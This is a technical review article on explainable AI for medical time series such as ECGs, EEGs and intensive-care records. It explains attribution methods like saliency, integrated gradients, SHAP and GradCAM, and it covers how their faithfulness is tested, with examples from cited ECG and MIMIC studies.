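# Explainable AI for Safety-Critical Medical Time Series: Auditing, User Support and Scientific Discovery

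## Medical signals, the models that read them and three uses of an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning that tries to show why a trained model produces its outputs. In medicine, much of this work concerns time series, which are measurements that a machine or a nurse repeats over seconds, hours or days, such as a heart tracing, a brain recording or an intensive-care patient's running record. Neural networks can now detect conditions in some of these recordings that human experts cannot see. But a network has millions of numerical parameters or more, and nobody can work out the reason for a diagnosis by reading them. An explanation is any additional output that accounts for a single prediction or for how the model behaves in general.

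People use explanations of a model for different purposes. A cardiologist needs to treat a patient, a hospital needs to decide whether to install the model, and a physiologist may hope that the model has learned something about the heart that isn't in the textbooks. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computes, and merely plausible if it only convinces an expert. These uses may not all need the same degree of faithfulness, or even faithfulness to the same thing, since the physiologist ultimately cares about the body and the hospital about the model.

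### Three kinds of recording

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard version has 12 channels, called leads, which record the same activity from different directions. Six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) record it from the arms and legs, and six chest leads (V1 to V6) record it from points across the chest. Only two of the limb leads are independent, and the other four can be calculated from those two by simple arithmetic.

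Each heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves. The P wave is a small bump that appears as the upper chambers activate. The QRS complex is a sharp spike that follows as the ventricles, the large lower chambers, activate. It consists of a dip (Q), a tall peak (R) and a second dip (S). The T wave is a broader bump that appears as the ventricles recover. Cardiologists measure the heights and timing of these waves, especially the PR interval (start of P to start of QRS), the width of the QRS complex, the level of the ST segment between QRS and T, and the QT interval (start of QRS to end of T).

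Many diagnostic rules are thresholds on such measurements. In complete left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, the signal reaches the left ventricle late and the QRS complex widens to at least 120 milliseconds. The Sokolow-Lyon index for left ventricular hypertrophy, an increase in that ventricle's muscle mass, adds the depth of the S wave in lead V1 to the height of the R wave in lead V5 and flags a sum above 3.5 millivolts.

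An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. It has no repeating unit like the heartbeat. Neurologists look mainly at its rhythms, which they sort by frequency, and at abnormal discharges such as those of a seizure. Each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many sources in the brain, as well as from eye blinks and muscle activity.

An intensive-care record is a large table that fills up over time. The version of the MIMIC database used in *Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?* (2026) has 60 variables: vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, laboratory values such as lactate and creatinine, and treatments such as antibiotics, dialysis and mechanical ventilation. Monitors supply some of these continuously, but a laboratory value exists only when somebody has drawn blood. The treatment columns record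 what the staff decided, so a model can learn to recognise a patient in trouble from the treatment doctors have already started.

### What goes into a model and what comes out

In the simplest arrangement, a model takes one recording and outputs one set of probabilities. Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, trained two convolutional networks (networks that slide small learned filters along the signal) on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 patients. Each input is 2.5 seconds of a 12-lead ECG, or a few heartbeats, sampled 100 times per second, which gives 250 × 12 = 3,000 voltages. The output is a number between 0 and 1 for each diagnostic category. These numbers don't have to add up to 1, so the same ECG can score high for both an old heart attack and hypertrophy.

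Other researchers use much the same input but train networks to predict different labels. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) reviews networks that estimate things no cardiologist reads from a tracing. The best-established case is a weak left ventricle, one that pumps out 35% or less of its blood with each beat. A 2019 network by Attia and colleagues found 86.3% of patients with this condition and correctly cleared 85.7% of the others. Further networks estimate blood potassium, the patient's age, or the risk of dying within a year. Cardiologists who reviewed a selection of normal-looking ECGs could not reliably identify the patterns behind the mortality predictions. There are also no established criteria for checking an explanation of a one-year mortality prediction, as there are for left bundle branch block.

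*RMS* (Hüser, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates, every five minutes, an intensive care patient's risk of respiratory failure within the next 24 hours. Failure is defined as a P/F ratio below 200 mmHg, where the P/F ratio is the oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. Arterial samples are infrequent, so a separate model estimates the missing values from continuous skin-sensor readings. An ensemble of decision trees computes the risk score from 15 clinical variables. Trees were chosen because they had outperformed deep networks on earlier tasks with this kind of record. When the score passes a threshold, an alarm sounds, and the system then stays silent for four hours.

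On stored records from a Swiss hospital, with its threshold set to catch 80% of failures, the model caught 65% of failures at least ten hours ahead. However, 55% of its alarms were false, so a nurse or doctor who hears one has to decide how to respond.

### One tracing, several kinds of explanation

Suppose a network assigns an ECG a 0.90 probability of complete left bundle branch block. A local explanation concerns only this prediction, while a global explanation describes how the network behaves across a group of patients.

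The most common local explanation is an attribution map, which assigns a score to every input point, here each of the 3,000 voltages. Software usually draws it as a heatmap over the tracing. There are several ways to compute the scores, and they measure different things.

Saliency takes the gradient of the output f with respect to each input value and keeps only its absolute value, |∂f/∂xᵢ|. A high score on the R wave in V1 means that a tiny change of voltage there would change the output a lot. The score has no sign, so the reader cannot tell whether a higher voltage would raise or lower the probability. It also holds only for tiny changes, and healthy and diseased QRS complexes differ by more than that.

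Integrated gradients deals with larger changes by starting from a baseline b, an input that should carry no information, such as a flat line. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real recording x and accumulates the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + t(x − b)] dt

The scores then add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. If the flat line gets a probability of 0.05, the 3,000 scores sum to 0.85, and each one is that point's share of the difference. Wherever the ECG tracing runs at zero volts, xᵢ − bᵢ is zero and so is the score. A level ST segment at zero volts therefore scores zero, even if the network is responding to the fact that it is level.

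GradCAM works on the network's internal features instead of the raw voltages. It takes the output of a late convolutional layer, weights each feature by how strongly the prediction responds to it, adds the weighted features up and stretches the result to the length of the tracing. The resulting map is coarse because late layers have low time resolution. In the smaller network of Wagner and colleagues, the filters alone shorten the time axis eightfold by the last convolutional layer, so one step covers at least 80 milliseconds, roughly the length of a normal QRS complex. If the first layer already blends the 12 leads, as in an ordinary one-dimensional network, plain GradCAM can show which times mattered but not which leads. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* still applies it to large recent ECG models, including one built on attention layers, which required first rearranging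 the internal features into a time series.

Occlusion needs no gradients. The analyst sets part of the signal to zero, reruns the model and measures how far the predicted probability falls. *Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Heart Disease Classification*, a systematic review, describes work by Bodini and colleagues that scores the P wave, QRS complex and T wave in this way. The method is easy to understand, but no patient produces a heartbeat with its QRS complex blanked out, so a network's response to one may reveal little about its response to real tracings.

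Shapley-based methods, of which SHAP is the best known, come from cooperative game theory. They treat a model's inputs as players who join a game one at a time. Each input's score is the change in the model's output when that input is added, averaged over every possible order. For example, suppose a model has two inputs, the QRS complex and the T wave, and outputs 0.05 with neither, 0.65 with only the QRS complex, 0.15 with only the T wave and 0.90 with both. The QRS complex raises the output by 0.60 if it is added first and by 0.75 if it is added second, so its score is 0.675. The T wave raises the output by 0.10 or 0.25, so its score is 0.175. The two scores sum to 0.85, the difference between the output with both inputs and the output with neither.

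With n players there are 2ⁿ combinations. The 15 variables of the respiratory alarm give 32,768, but 3,000 separate voltages give too many to evaluate without grouping or approximation. This is one reason Shapley scores suit tables of clinical variables. Hüser and colleagues use them to check that the risk moves with each variable in a physiologically sensible direction.

Two other methods recur in the literature. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output backwards through the network, layer by layer, keeping the total roughly constant. LIME perturbs the recording many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, as Di Martino and Delmastro (2022) explain in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*.

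Averaging local maps can also produce a global explanation. Wagner and colleagues align the beats of the 100 recordings that score highest for a diagnosis and average their maps, a hybrid they call "glocal". This is unusually easy with ECGs because heartbeats can be aligned with one another, while EEGs can't be aligned this way.

Some explanations do not use a map. A concept test measures whether the network's prediction responds to a medical concept that the analyst has named in advance, such as "QRS wider than 120 milliseconds", and returns a score for that concept and diagnosis. The method is global, and it can only find responses to the concepts that the analyst chose to test.

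A prototype-based model classifies a new ECG by its similarity to stored example recordings, called prototypes. The model explains its classification by showing the clinician the prototype that matched. A variant stores short characteristic pieces of recordings, called shapelets. The clinician sees a real waveform but still has to work out how it resembles the new ECG.

A counterfactual is an altered version of the recording that changes the prediction. For the patient with a bundle branch block it might be the same tracing with a narrower QRS complex, at which the probability drops from 0.90 to below 0.50. Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, give the usual recipe, which is to search for a new signal x′ that minimises

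λ × loss(f(x′), desired class) + distance(x, x′)

The loss term pushes the prediction into the other class, the distance term keeps the change small, and λ sets the balance between them. Because faint, meaningless disturbances can flip a neural network's output, a search that uses only these two terms can find one of them instead of a meaningful change. It can also produce an abrupt peak that no heart would generate. Parts of a time series also depend on each other, so narrowing the QRS complex ought to shift the ST segment and T wave as well. Some methods therefore find the most similar real recording from the other class and splice in the relevant stretch.

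### Why a signal is harder to explain than a photograph

Most attribution methods were first developed for photographs. If a heatmap highlights a dog's ear, the viewer has a fair idea of what the network used, although it could be the fur. The same kind of heatmap on an electrocardiogram leaves the viewer much less certain about what the network used.

When a heatmap highlights the T wave, the network may be responding to the wave's height, which often rises when blood potassium is too high. It may also be responding to the wave's shape, such as pointing down instead of up, or to where the wave ends, which marks the end of the QT interval that some drugs lengthen dangerously. The heatmap is identical in all three cases, but a doctor would order a potassium test in the first and review the patient's prescriptions in the third.

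Wagner and colleagues ran into this problem with left bundle branch block. Their averaged maps concentrated on lead V1 and gave most weight to the R peak. The textbook criterion is the width of the QRS complex, which they concede is hard to see in an attribution map. Only a concept test showed that both networks were using QRS width. Information in the spacing between beats is even harder to see, because averaging over single beats removes it.

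In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) isolate the difficulty with a network small enough to build by hand. The inputs are pure waves, some oscillating about once per second and others about four times. One filter passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz, the other passes those above, and the network compares how much gets through each. These steps fully explain the network's output, but hardly anyone would guess them from the evenly spaced highlights that integrated gradients produces when applied to the time points.

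To address this, they change the units of the explanation and leave the model alone. They convert the signal into its frequencies, z = T(x), and compute integrated gradients for the same network with respect to z. The map now has a single bar, at 1 Hz for a slow wave and at 4 Hz for a fast one. For a network that detects seizures in EEGs, they use a transform that separates the mixed electrode signals into independent sources. This seems like real progress for rhythms, but the analyst has to choose the transform, and that choice limits what the explanation can show. A frequency map would show QRS width poorly, because the effect of the width is spread over many frequencies.

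The number of inputs is a further obstacle. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021) notes that it multiplies with the number of time steps. Sixty intensive-care variables recorded every five minutes produce 17,280 importance scores per patient per day. Channels also overlap. Lead III of an ECG is exactly lead II minus lead I, so a network can get the same information from different leads, and which lead an importance map highlights depends partly on chance during training.

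### Three uses

Wagner and colleagues distinguish three uses of an explanation: providing side information to medical experts, auditing a model before deployment, and scientific discovery. The distinction matters because the reader, the decision and the consequences of an error differ between uses.

Side information goes to a clinician with one patient, so the explanation is local. The clinician has to decide whether to act on the model's output, for example by ordering an ultrasound after an ECG suggests a weak ventricle, or by going to the bedside when the respiratory alarm sounds. A good explanation would help the clinician tell correct alarms from false ones. A wrong but convincing one can lend support to a false alarm, which leads to needless tests and worry, or cast doubt on a correct alarm, which leaves the patient untreated. Each wrong explanation affects one patient, and the clinician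 can check it against other evidence, including symptoms, blood results and the tracing itself. Wagner and colleagues leave this use aside because, in their view, only studies with cardiologists can settle whether it works. Di Martino and Delmastro would also give explanations to patients, particularly those whom a device monitors at home, who can check far less for themselves than clinicians can.

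An audit is a systematic check of what a model relies on. Developers, hospitals and certifying bodies use it to decide whether to release, restrict, retrain or reject the model. They need to know how the model behaves across groups of patients, so a heatmap for a single patient is of little use to them. They also have to assess models as already built, which is why Wagner and colleagues concentrate on methods that work on a network after training. Auditors most fear shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. An explanation that hides a shortcut can lead them to approve a defective model and expose every patient it assesses to the defect. Wrongly rejecting a sound model deprives patients of a useful test.

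Besides explanations, tests on another hospital's data can expose a model's weaknesses. When Hüser and colleagues added medication variables to their respiratory model, its performance improved slightly on data from its original hospital but was poor on records from Amsterdam, where doctors used certain diuretics, heparin and the sedative propofol differently. Shaulian and colleagues argue that such external tests may matter more than a visually convincing explanation when deciding whether to deploy a model.

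In discovery, a researcher studies the model to learn about the data. If a network can predict something from the ECG, the ECG contains information about it, and an explanation might show where. The researcher uses the explanation to decide which hypothesis deserves a proper study, or whether an existing diagnostic criterion should be re-examined. For example, *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* uses a version of GradCAM to look for differences between the ECGs of men and women, which a network can tell apart but doctors cannot.

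Earlier heatmap findings for sex classification had pointed to the downslope of the R wave. *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* applied the same method to the same task, but its maps did not consistently highlight the downslope. Physicians who studied the maps could not name any waveform to which the model reliably responded. One possible reason is that the network took in ten seconds of signal at a time, which may have spread the highlights over many beats.

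In scientific discovery, a mistaken explanation wastes money and years of work before it harms anyone's health, and a follow-up experiment can correct it. But a researcher has less to check the explanation against than a clinician or an auditor does, because a discovery goes beyond what the textbooks already say.

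## What a faithful explanation is and how faithfulness is tested

A cardiologist can see whether a heatmap highlights sensible parts of an ECG, but not whether the network used those parts. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate plausibility (how convincing an explanation is) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's computation). An explanation can have either property without the other. A text generator trained on doctors' written reasoning could produce a convincing reason for any diagnosis, whether or not that reason matches what the diagnostic network computed. Conversely, if a network recognises a disease by the electrical hum of one hospital's ECG machine, a faithful heatmap would highlight the hum and look like nonsense to a doctor. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst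 case, because people act on it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that expert approval isn't evidence of faithfulness, since experts who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Agreement with an expert's marks on the tracing isn't evidence either, because a model that is wrong also needs an accurate explanation. Nor do better decisions by users prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system for text whose heatmap highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking maps and make better decisions, although the highlighted words would be unrelated to the model's computation. Models built to be interpretable, such as the prototype networks that display a matching ECG, must also be tested for faithfulness.

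Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, divide faithfulness into two parts. An explanation is sound if what it conveys about the model is correct. It is complete if it covers the model's whole behaviour, so that a reader could work out the output for any given input. The explanation "This network responds to QRS width" may be sound, but it is incomplete because nobody could calculate an output probability, such as 0.90, from it. A small decision tree fitted to imitate the network is complete because it yields an output for every ECG, but it is unsound wherever that output differs from the network's. The usual measure of the tree's soundness is the share of cases on which the two agree.

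Attribution maps are never complete in this sense. The completeness of integrated gradients is a different property with the same name. A reader who knows that 3,000 scores sum to 0.85 still can't tell what the network would output if the QRS complex were narrower. Markus and colleagues found no test of completeness for attribution maps, and most of the tests they found measure soundness.

An explanation much simpler than the model also cannot be perfectly sound. It leaves something out, so it will mislead for some inputs, and researchers have found such inputs for one method after another and declared each method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a set of similar inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

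### One model, all good models or the body

So far, faithfulness has meant that an explanation accurately describes one trained model. An explanation can also be meant to describe what all equally good models share, or the process in the body that produced the data.

Suppose two networks detect an old heart attack equally well, one from leads II and III and the other from leads I and II. Both have the same information, since any two of leads I, II and III determine the third. "Lead I matters" is true only of the second network, but both networks rely on the information in two independent limb leads. Neither fact describes the process in the body, where a scar in the heart muscle no longer conducts normally and this alters the voltages in many leads at once.

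*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that a technical choice in computing Shapley scores can determine whether an explanation is faithful to the model or to the data. Shapley scores require the model's output when some inputs are unknown, and there are two ways to fill in those inputs. The interventional method draws them from other patients, regardless of what is known about this patient. The observational method draws values that usually occur with the known ones.

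Suppose a model predicts risk from waist circumference alone, and its output is the waist measurement in standard deviations from the average. Body mass index (BMI) has a correlation of 0.8 with waist, and the patient is one standard deviation above average on both. Interventional scores are 1 for waist and 0 for BMI, which matches how the model works. Observational scores also credit BMI, because the expected waist given only the BMI is 0.8. BMI therefore contributes 0.8 if it is added first and nothing if it is added after waist, so its score is the average, 0.4. Waist gets the remaining 0.6. Chen and colleagues observed this effect in health survey data on 25,535 people, where BMI received credit in a model of five-year mortality that did not use it.

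For someone auditing a model, an explanation that credits a feature the model does not use is wrong. In an experiment with loan data, Chen and colleagues reset applicants' features to average values in order of the features' scores. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with interventional scores, because observational scores sometimes highlighted features that the model did not use.

The result was reversed for gene discovery. The experiment combined real gene measurements from leukaemia patients with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational scores ranked more of the 40 near the top. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, so an accurate account of the model missed genes that affected the response. However, a high observational score doesn't show that a feature affects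 the body, because a feature can score highly just by correlating with the outcome. BMI would still get its score of 0.4 even if body fat harmed no one.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* makes the idea of "equally good models" precise. The 2018 paper starts from a reference model f_ref and a tolerance ε, and collects every model in a chosen family F whose expected error is at most ε worse:

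R(ε) = { f in F : expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of f_ref + ε }

This collection is called the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. An analyst can look for the smallest and largest reliance on a variable among the models in the set. If even the smallest is high, every good model in the family relies heavily on that variable. If the smallest is zero, as it would be for lead I, the variable is replaceable.

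*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) notes that Rashomon sets are very hard to compute for all but simple families of models, and shows that existing importance measures computed over the set are themselves unstable. With neural networks, researchers usually train only a handful of models, which is a tiny sample of the set.

An audit must explain the particular model being audited, because that model may not rely on the same features as other good models. If the network a hospital will install relies on hum from the recording machine, the audit needs to reveal this even if other networks don't use it.

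### Testing without an answer key

Nobody can look up which voltages a network used, so tests of faithfulness check for something that should follow if the explanation is faithful. In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) counted 52 evaluation measures in the available software. Only two were developed specifically for time series, and none were designed for frequency-based explanations. They also found that the same explanation method can produce substantially different maps in different software packages, so a test result strictly applies only to the implementation tested.

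### Deleting the highlighted points

A deletion test uses a trained network, a set of recordings and their attribution maps. The analyst replaces the highest-scoring points in each recording with supposedly uninformative values, reruns the network and measures how much its performance drops or its predictions change. If the map correctly identifies the points the network relies on, the effect should be large.

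In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this test to ECGs. They replaced the top 1% of points with values on a straight line between neighbouring points, plus some random noise, then did the same for the next 1%, and so on for 30 steps. After each step they recomputed the AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it (0.5 is equivalent to guessing).

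Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, also run the test in reverse, deleting the lowest-scoring points first, which should barely change the output. They combine the two results in a harmonic mean, so a method has to identify both the important and the unimportant points to score well.

Passing a deletion test shows that the highlighted points, as a group, matter more to the network than randomly chosen points. It doesn't show whether the sizes of the scores are right or which property of a highlighted wave the network uses. The test also assumes that each point contributes independently. If either of two QRS complexes is enough for the network's prediction, deleting one changes nothing. If the test measures accuracy or AUROC, a correct map of a bad model can score poorly, because deleting a shortcut may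 improve performance. The change in the network's own output is therefore a better measure.

Deletion also has a more serious flaw, which occlusion shares. The output may change just because the altered signal is unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect with photographs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of normal images correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. When they trained new networks on images altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the images, and the original network failed mainly because it hadn't been trained on images like these.

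They also built an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of which carry information. They then tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 useless inputs first. In the ordinary deletion test, performance still fell quickly, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, performance stayed level until the test had removed all 12 useless inputs, or 75% of the total.

Their proposed remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the highlighted points from both the training and the test data and trains new networks from scratch, five times for each setting. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks being tested are then no longer the one that the map explains. Redundant inputs make this worse. Suppose a network relies entirely on lead III and the map correctly highlights lead III. After lead III is deleted, a retrained network can calculate the same values from leads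 I and II, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the map would wrongly fail the test. Turbé and colleagues conclude that ROAR describes the dataset more than the original network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR also persistently favours blurry maps, as does ROAD ("remove and debias"), which Arends and colleagues adapted for their ECG test.

Turbé and colleagues propose dealing with the problem during the original training by corrupting a random share of the points in every batch of data. They later use the same kind of corruption in the deletion test, so the network has already been trained on similar signals and does not need retraining. This seems the cleanest solution for researchers who train their own networks. It is less useful to a hospital auditing a finished product, because a network trained on corrupted signals may work differently from the one in the product.

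### Contributions that cancel

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) identifies another flaw. Some points push a prediction up and others push it down, so their effects cancel when the test deletes both kinds together.

Suppose a network predicts a 0.90 probability that a patient will die in hospital. A good map identifies the two most influential points. Deleting one lowers the probability to 0.60, and deleting the other as well brings it back to 0.90. A poor map picks two minor points, and deleting them one at a time lowers the probability to 0.85 and then 0.80. The usual test compares only the first and last probabilities, so the good map scores 0 and the poor one scores 0.10.

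The remedy is to delete the points one at a time, in order of their absolute scores, and add up every change along the way. Jang and colleagues define the cumulative prediction difference (CPD) as

CPD = Σ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁, summed from k = 0 to K − 1

Here xₖ is the recording without its k highest-scoring points, F is the list of class probabilities, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes over all classes. In the example, each change in the probability of death comes with an equal and opposite change in the probability of survival, so a change of 0.30 counts as 0.60. The good map scores 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 and the poor one 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, deletes the lowest-scoring points first and should stay small.

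This correction changes which methods look good. Jang and colleagues tested a network that predicts death from the intensive-care records in MIMIC-III. One older measure is the share of predictions that stay the same after the top 10% of points are deleted, where lower is better. Integrated gradients ranked by absolute score left 97.4% of predictions unchanged. Extrmask, a recent method that learns which points to mask, left 93.0% unchanged, so integrated gradients looked much weaker. When they ranked integrated gradients by signed score instead, so that the deleted points all pushed in one direction, the share fell to 85.5%, the best result in the group. On CPD over 50 deletions, integrated gradients ranked by absolute score reached 0.342 and Extrmask only 0.204.

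They then improved integrated gradients itself. The standard version scales the whole recording up from zero, so the network sees a series of faint copies that may resemble no real patient. The relationships between time points also stay the same throughout, so the method never observes what happens when they break. The new method, also named TIMING, scales up only randomly chosen stretches of the recording and holds the rest at their real values:

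point on the path = α(M ⊙ x) + (1 − M) ⊙ x

M contains a 1 for each value to scale and a 0 for each value to hold fixed, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and α runs from 0 to 1. A value's final score is the average of its scores over many random choices of M that include it.

On MIMIC-III, TIMING reached a CPD of 0.366 against 0.342 for integrated gradients. The gap is about the size of the standard error on either number (0.021), so the gain is modest at best. With 10% of points deleted, the improvement across six datasets ranged from 1.0% on freezer sensor data to 109.8% on boiler data, and was 8.7% on MIMIC-III and 11.1% on an epilepsy dataset. However, unlike those of integrated gradients, TIMING's scores do not add up to the change in output.

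CPD also has weaknesses. Jang and colleagues warn that a method can inflate its CPD score by deliberately alternating positive and negative points. The test still replaces values with zeros or averages, so it can still give the model unfamiliar signals. The same team designed both the measure and the method that scores best on it, so independent tests would be useful.

### Randomising the weights

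A network's weights contain everything it has learned, so if randomizing them doesn't change an explanation, the explanation can't describe what the network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test. The analyst computes a saliency map for the trained network, then replaces the network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting with the output layer and continuing towards the input. After each step, the analyst computes a new map and its correlation with the original. In a related test, the analyst shuffles the training labels and trains a second network until it has memorised them. If the map for a CT scan looks the same whether the network was trained on real or shuffled diagnoses, it does not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

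Both tests catch methods that mainly trace the outlines of the input. Adebayo and colleagues compare these methods with an edge detector, a simple image filter that produces attractive maps without using a network. An ECG equivalent would highlight every steep slope, including the QRS complex in every patient, and cardiologists would often find this plausible.

The result of a randomisation test can depend on how the analyst measures similarity. For one image of a bird, the map from integrated gradients still showed the bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers. Its correlation with the original map remained high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to zero almost immediately when they included them. This is partly because integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, so a tall R peak in an ECG tends to get a large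 score, positive or negative, whatever the weights are. A user who looks only at the intensity of the colours would be misled, because the change appears in the signs.

Failing this test is strong evidence against a method, but passing it is only weak evidence for it, because a method that used the weights to generate meaningless noise would also pass.

### Comparing training runs

Arends and colleagues also trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, using the same data but different random starting weights. They computed a map of the same ECG for each network and calculated how well the ten maps correlated. High correlation is supposed to show that a method is reliable.

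The test assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption. The limb-lead example, where one network uses lead I and another doesn't, shows the weakness of this assumption. A faithful method should give these networks different maps, but the test would count that difference against the method. Arends and colleagues themselves suggest that agreement is probably low because training can produce different but equally valid internal representations.

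They also appeal to implementation invariance, the principle that functionally equivalent models should get the same explanation. But the principle applies only to networks that give identical outputs for every input. Two networks with similarly high AUROCs can give different predictions for the same patient, and their predictions can differ even more on altered signals.

High agreement between networks' maps does not prove that the maps are faithful either. A filter that highlights steep slopes in the signal ignores the network, so it gives the same map for all ten networks, a correlation of 1. Comparing maps across networks is therefore a poor test of faithfulness to one model, but it is much better for testing whether a finding holds across good models. It is mainly useful in discovery, where a pattern that disappears with a new random start is hardly worth a clinical study. Even a pattern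 that all ten networks share can be a shortcut they learned from the same flawed data.

### Training on a target whose location is known

The remaining approach is to set a task whose answer lies in a known part of the signal. Wagner and colleagues trained networks to estimate the height of a wave (P, R or T) in each of the 12 leads. When a network estimates the height of the T wave in lead V1, a good map should concentrate on that lead and that wave.

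To check the lead, they compute the spatial specificity. For each lead i, they square the scores at all time points, add them up and take the square root, which gives the norm ‖aᵢ‖. The specificity for target lead l is that lead's share of the total:

s = ‖aₗ‖ / (‖a₁‖ + ‖a₂‖ + … + ‖a₁₂‖)

If the norm is 6 in the target lead and 0.5 in each of the other 11, the score is s = 6 / (6 + 5.5) = 0.52. If the norm were the same in all 12 leads, s would be 1/12, or 0.083. A score near one half can therefore reflect strong concentration in the target lead, which in this example has 12 times the norm of any other lead.

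To check the timing, they cut the map into beats, each from 300 milliseconds before the R peak to 500 milliseconds after it. They combine the leads and average the beats into a curve of 80 points. For a network that estimates T-wave height, the curve should be highest around the T wave.

A pass shows that the method can find the right place when the place is known. A failure is ambiguous, because the network may be using another part of the ECG. It could calculate the T wave in lead III from leads I and II, and a perfectly faithful map would then have a spatial specificity near zero. It could also use the R peak to work out where the T wave should be, as Wagner and colleagues acknowledge, in which case a faithful map should highlight the R peak too. The chest leads allow a fairer test of spatial specificity than the limb leads because no simple formula links one chest lead to another. Even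 a method that works on a network trained to measure waves may fail on one trained to diagnose heart attacks.

The same doubt applies to artificial data with planted patterns. Turbé and colleagues point out that a network may need only part of the planted pattern, or may pick up information outside it. Jang and colleagues found that two measures ranked methods differently on an artificial dataset called Switch-Feature. One method, ContraLSP, recovered far more of the planted points than another, TIMING (0.85 against 0.43 on a measure of recall, where 1 is perfect), but TIMING had the higher CPD (0.208 against 0.158). ContraLSP may have been better at finding the pattern in the data and TIMING at finding the part of it that the network used, but neither number is enough to confirm this.

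## How common methods score on heart tracings and intensive-care records

Every test of faithfulness has a known weakness, so the most informative studies apply several tests to the same networks. In March 2026 Arends and colleagues did this for 12 attribution methods, using 873,710 ECGs that a hospital in Utrecht recorded from 192,257 patients. From each ten-second recording they used the median beat, a single representative heartbeat that the ECG machine computes by aligning all the beats and suppressing the noise. They trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, 90 in all. They set aside 1,351 ECGs from 250 patients for testing and computed more than 1.5 million attribution maps.

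The networks' mean AUROC exceeded 0.95 for every diagnosis, so poor networks alone can't explain the poor maps. But the median beat removes the spacing between heartbeats, and several of the nine diagnoses are about rhythm, including sinus bradycardia (a slow heartbeat) and atrial fibrillation (an irregular one). For these, the networks must have used indirect signs, such as the missing P wave in atrial fibrillation or the longer QT interval that comes with a slow heart. This may be why bradycardia was the hardest diagnosis. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that drops when a network raises many false alarms, was 0.64, while the other eight were all above 0.85. Because the networks had to use indirect signs, nobody can say in advance what a correct map for bradycardia should look like.

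### Twelve methods on one heartbeat

Some of the 12 methods, including saliency, measure how much a small change at each point would alter the output. SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of many slightly noisy copies of the recording. Other methods, including integrated gradients, measure each point's contribution relative to a baseline. DeepLift does this by comparing the network's internal activations for the recording with those for the baseline. GradientSHAP and DeepLiftSHAP average over several baselines to approximate Shapley scores. Guided GradCAM multiplies the coarse GradCAM map by the finer map from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network.

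Maps from different families had little in common. Within the contribution family, GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of integrated gradients correlated at 0.96, but DeepLiftSHAP correlated at only 0.34 with the other methods in the family. GradCAM correlated below 0.10 even with Guided GradCAM, which is partly built from GradCAM.

Arends and colleagues don't count this disagreement as a failure, because the methods measure different quantities. For example, Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient at each point by the voltage there. It uses the same gradients as saliency, but its maps resemble those of integrated gradients because both methods give more weight to tall waves. An author who publishes a single heatmap has therefore chosen one of several quantities, and readers need to know which.

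For most methods, maps of the same ECG from two networks trained separately on the same data agreed moderately, with average correlations of 0.41 to 0.65. SmoothGrad was the most stable at 0.82 and Guided GradCAM the least at 0.29. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one map that the other can predict, which is roughly 17% to 42% for most methods, 67% for SmoothGrad and 8% for Guided GradCAM.

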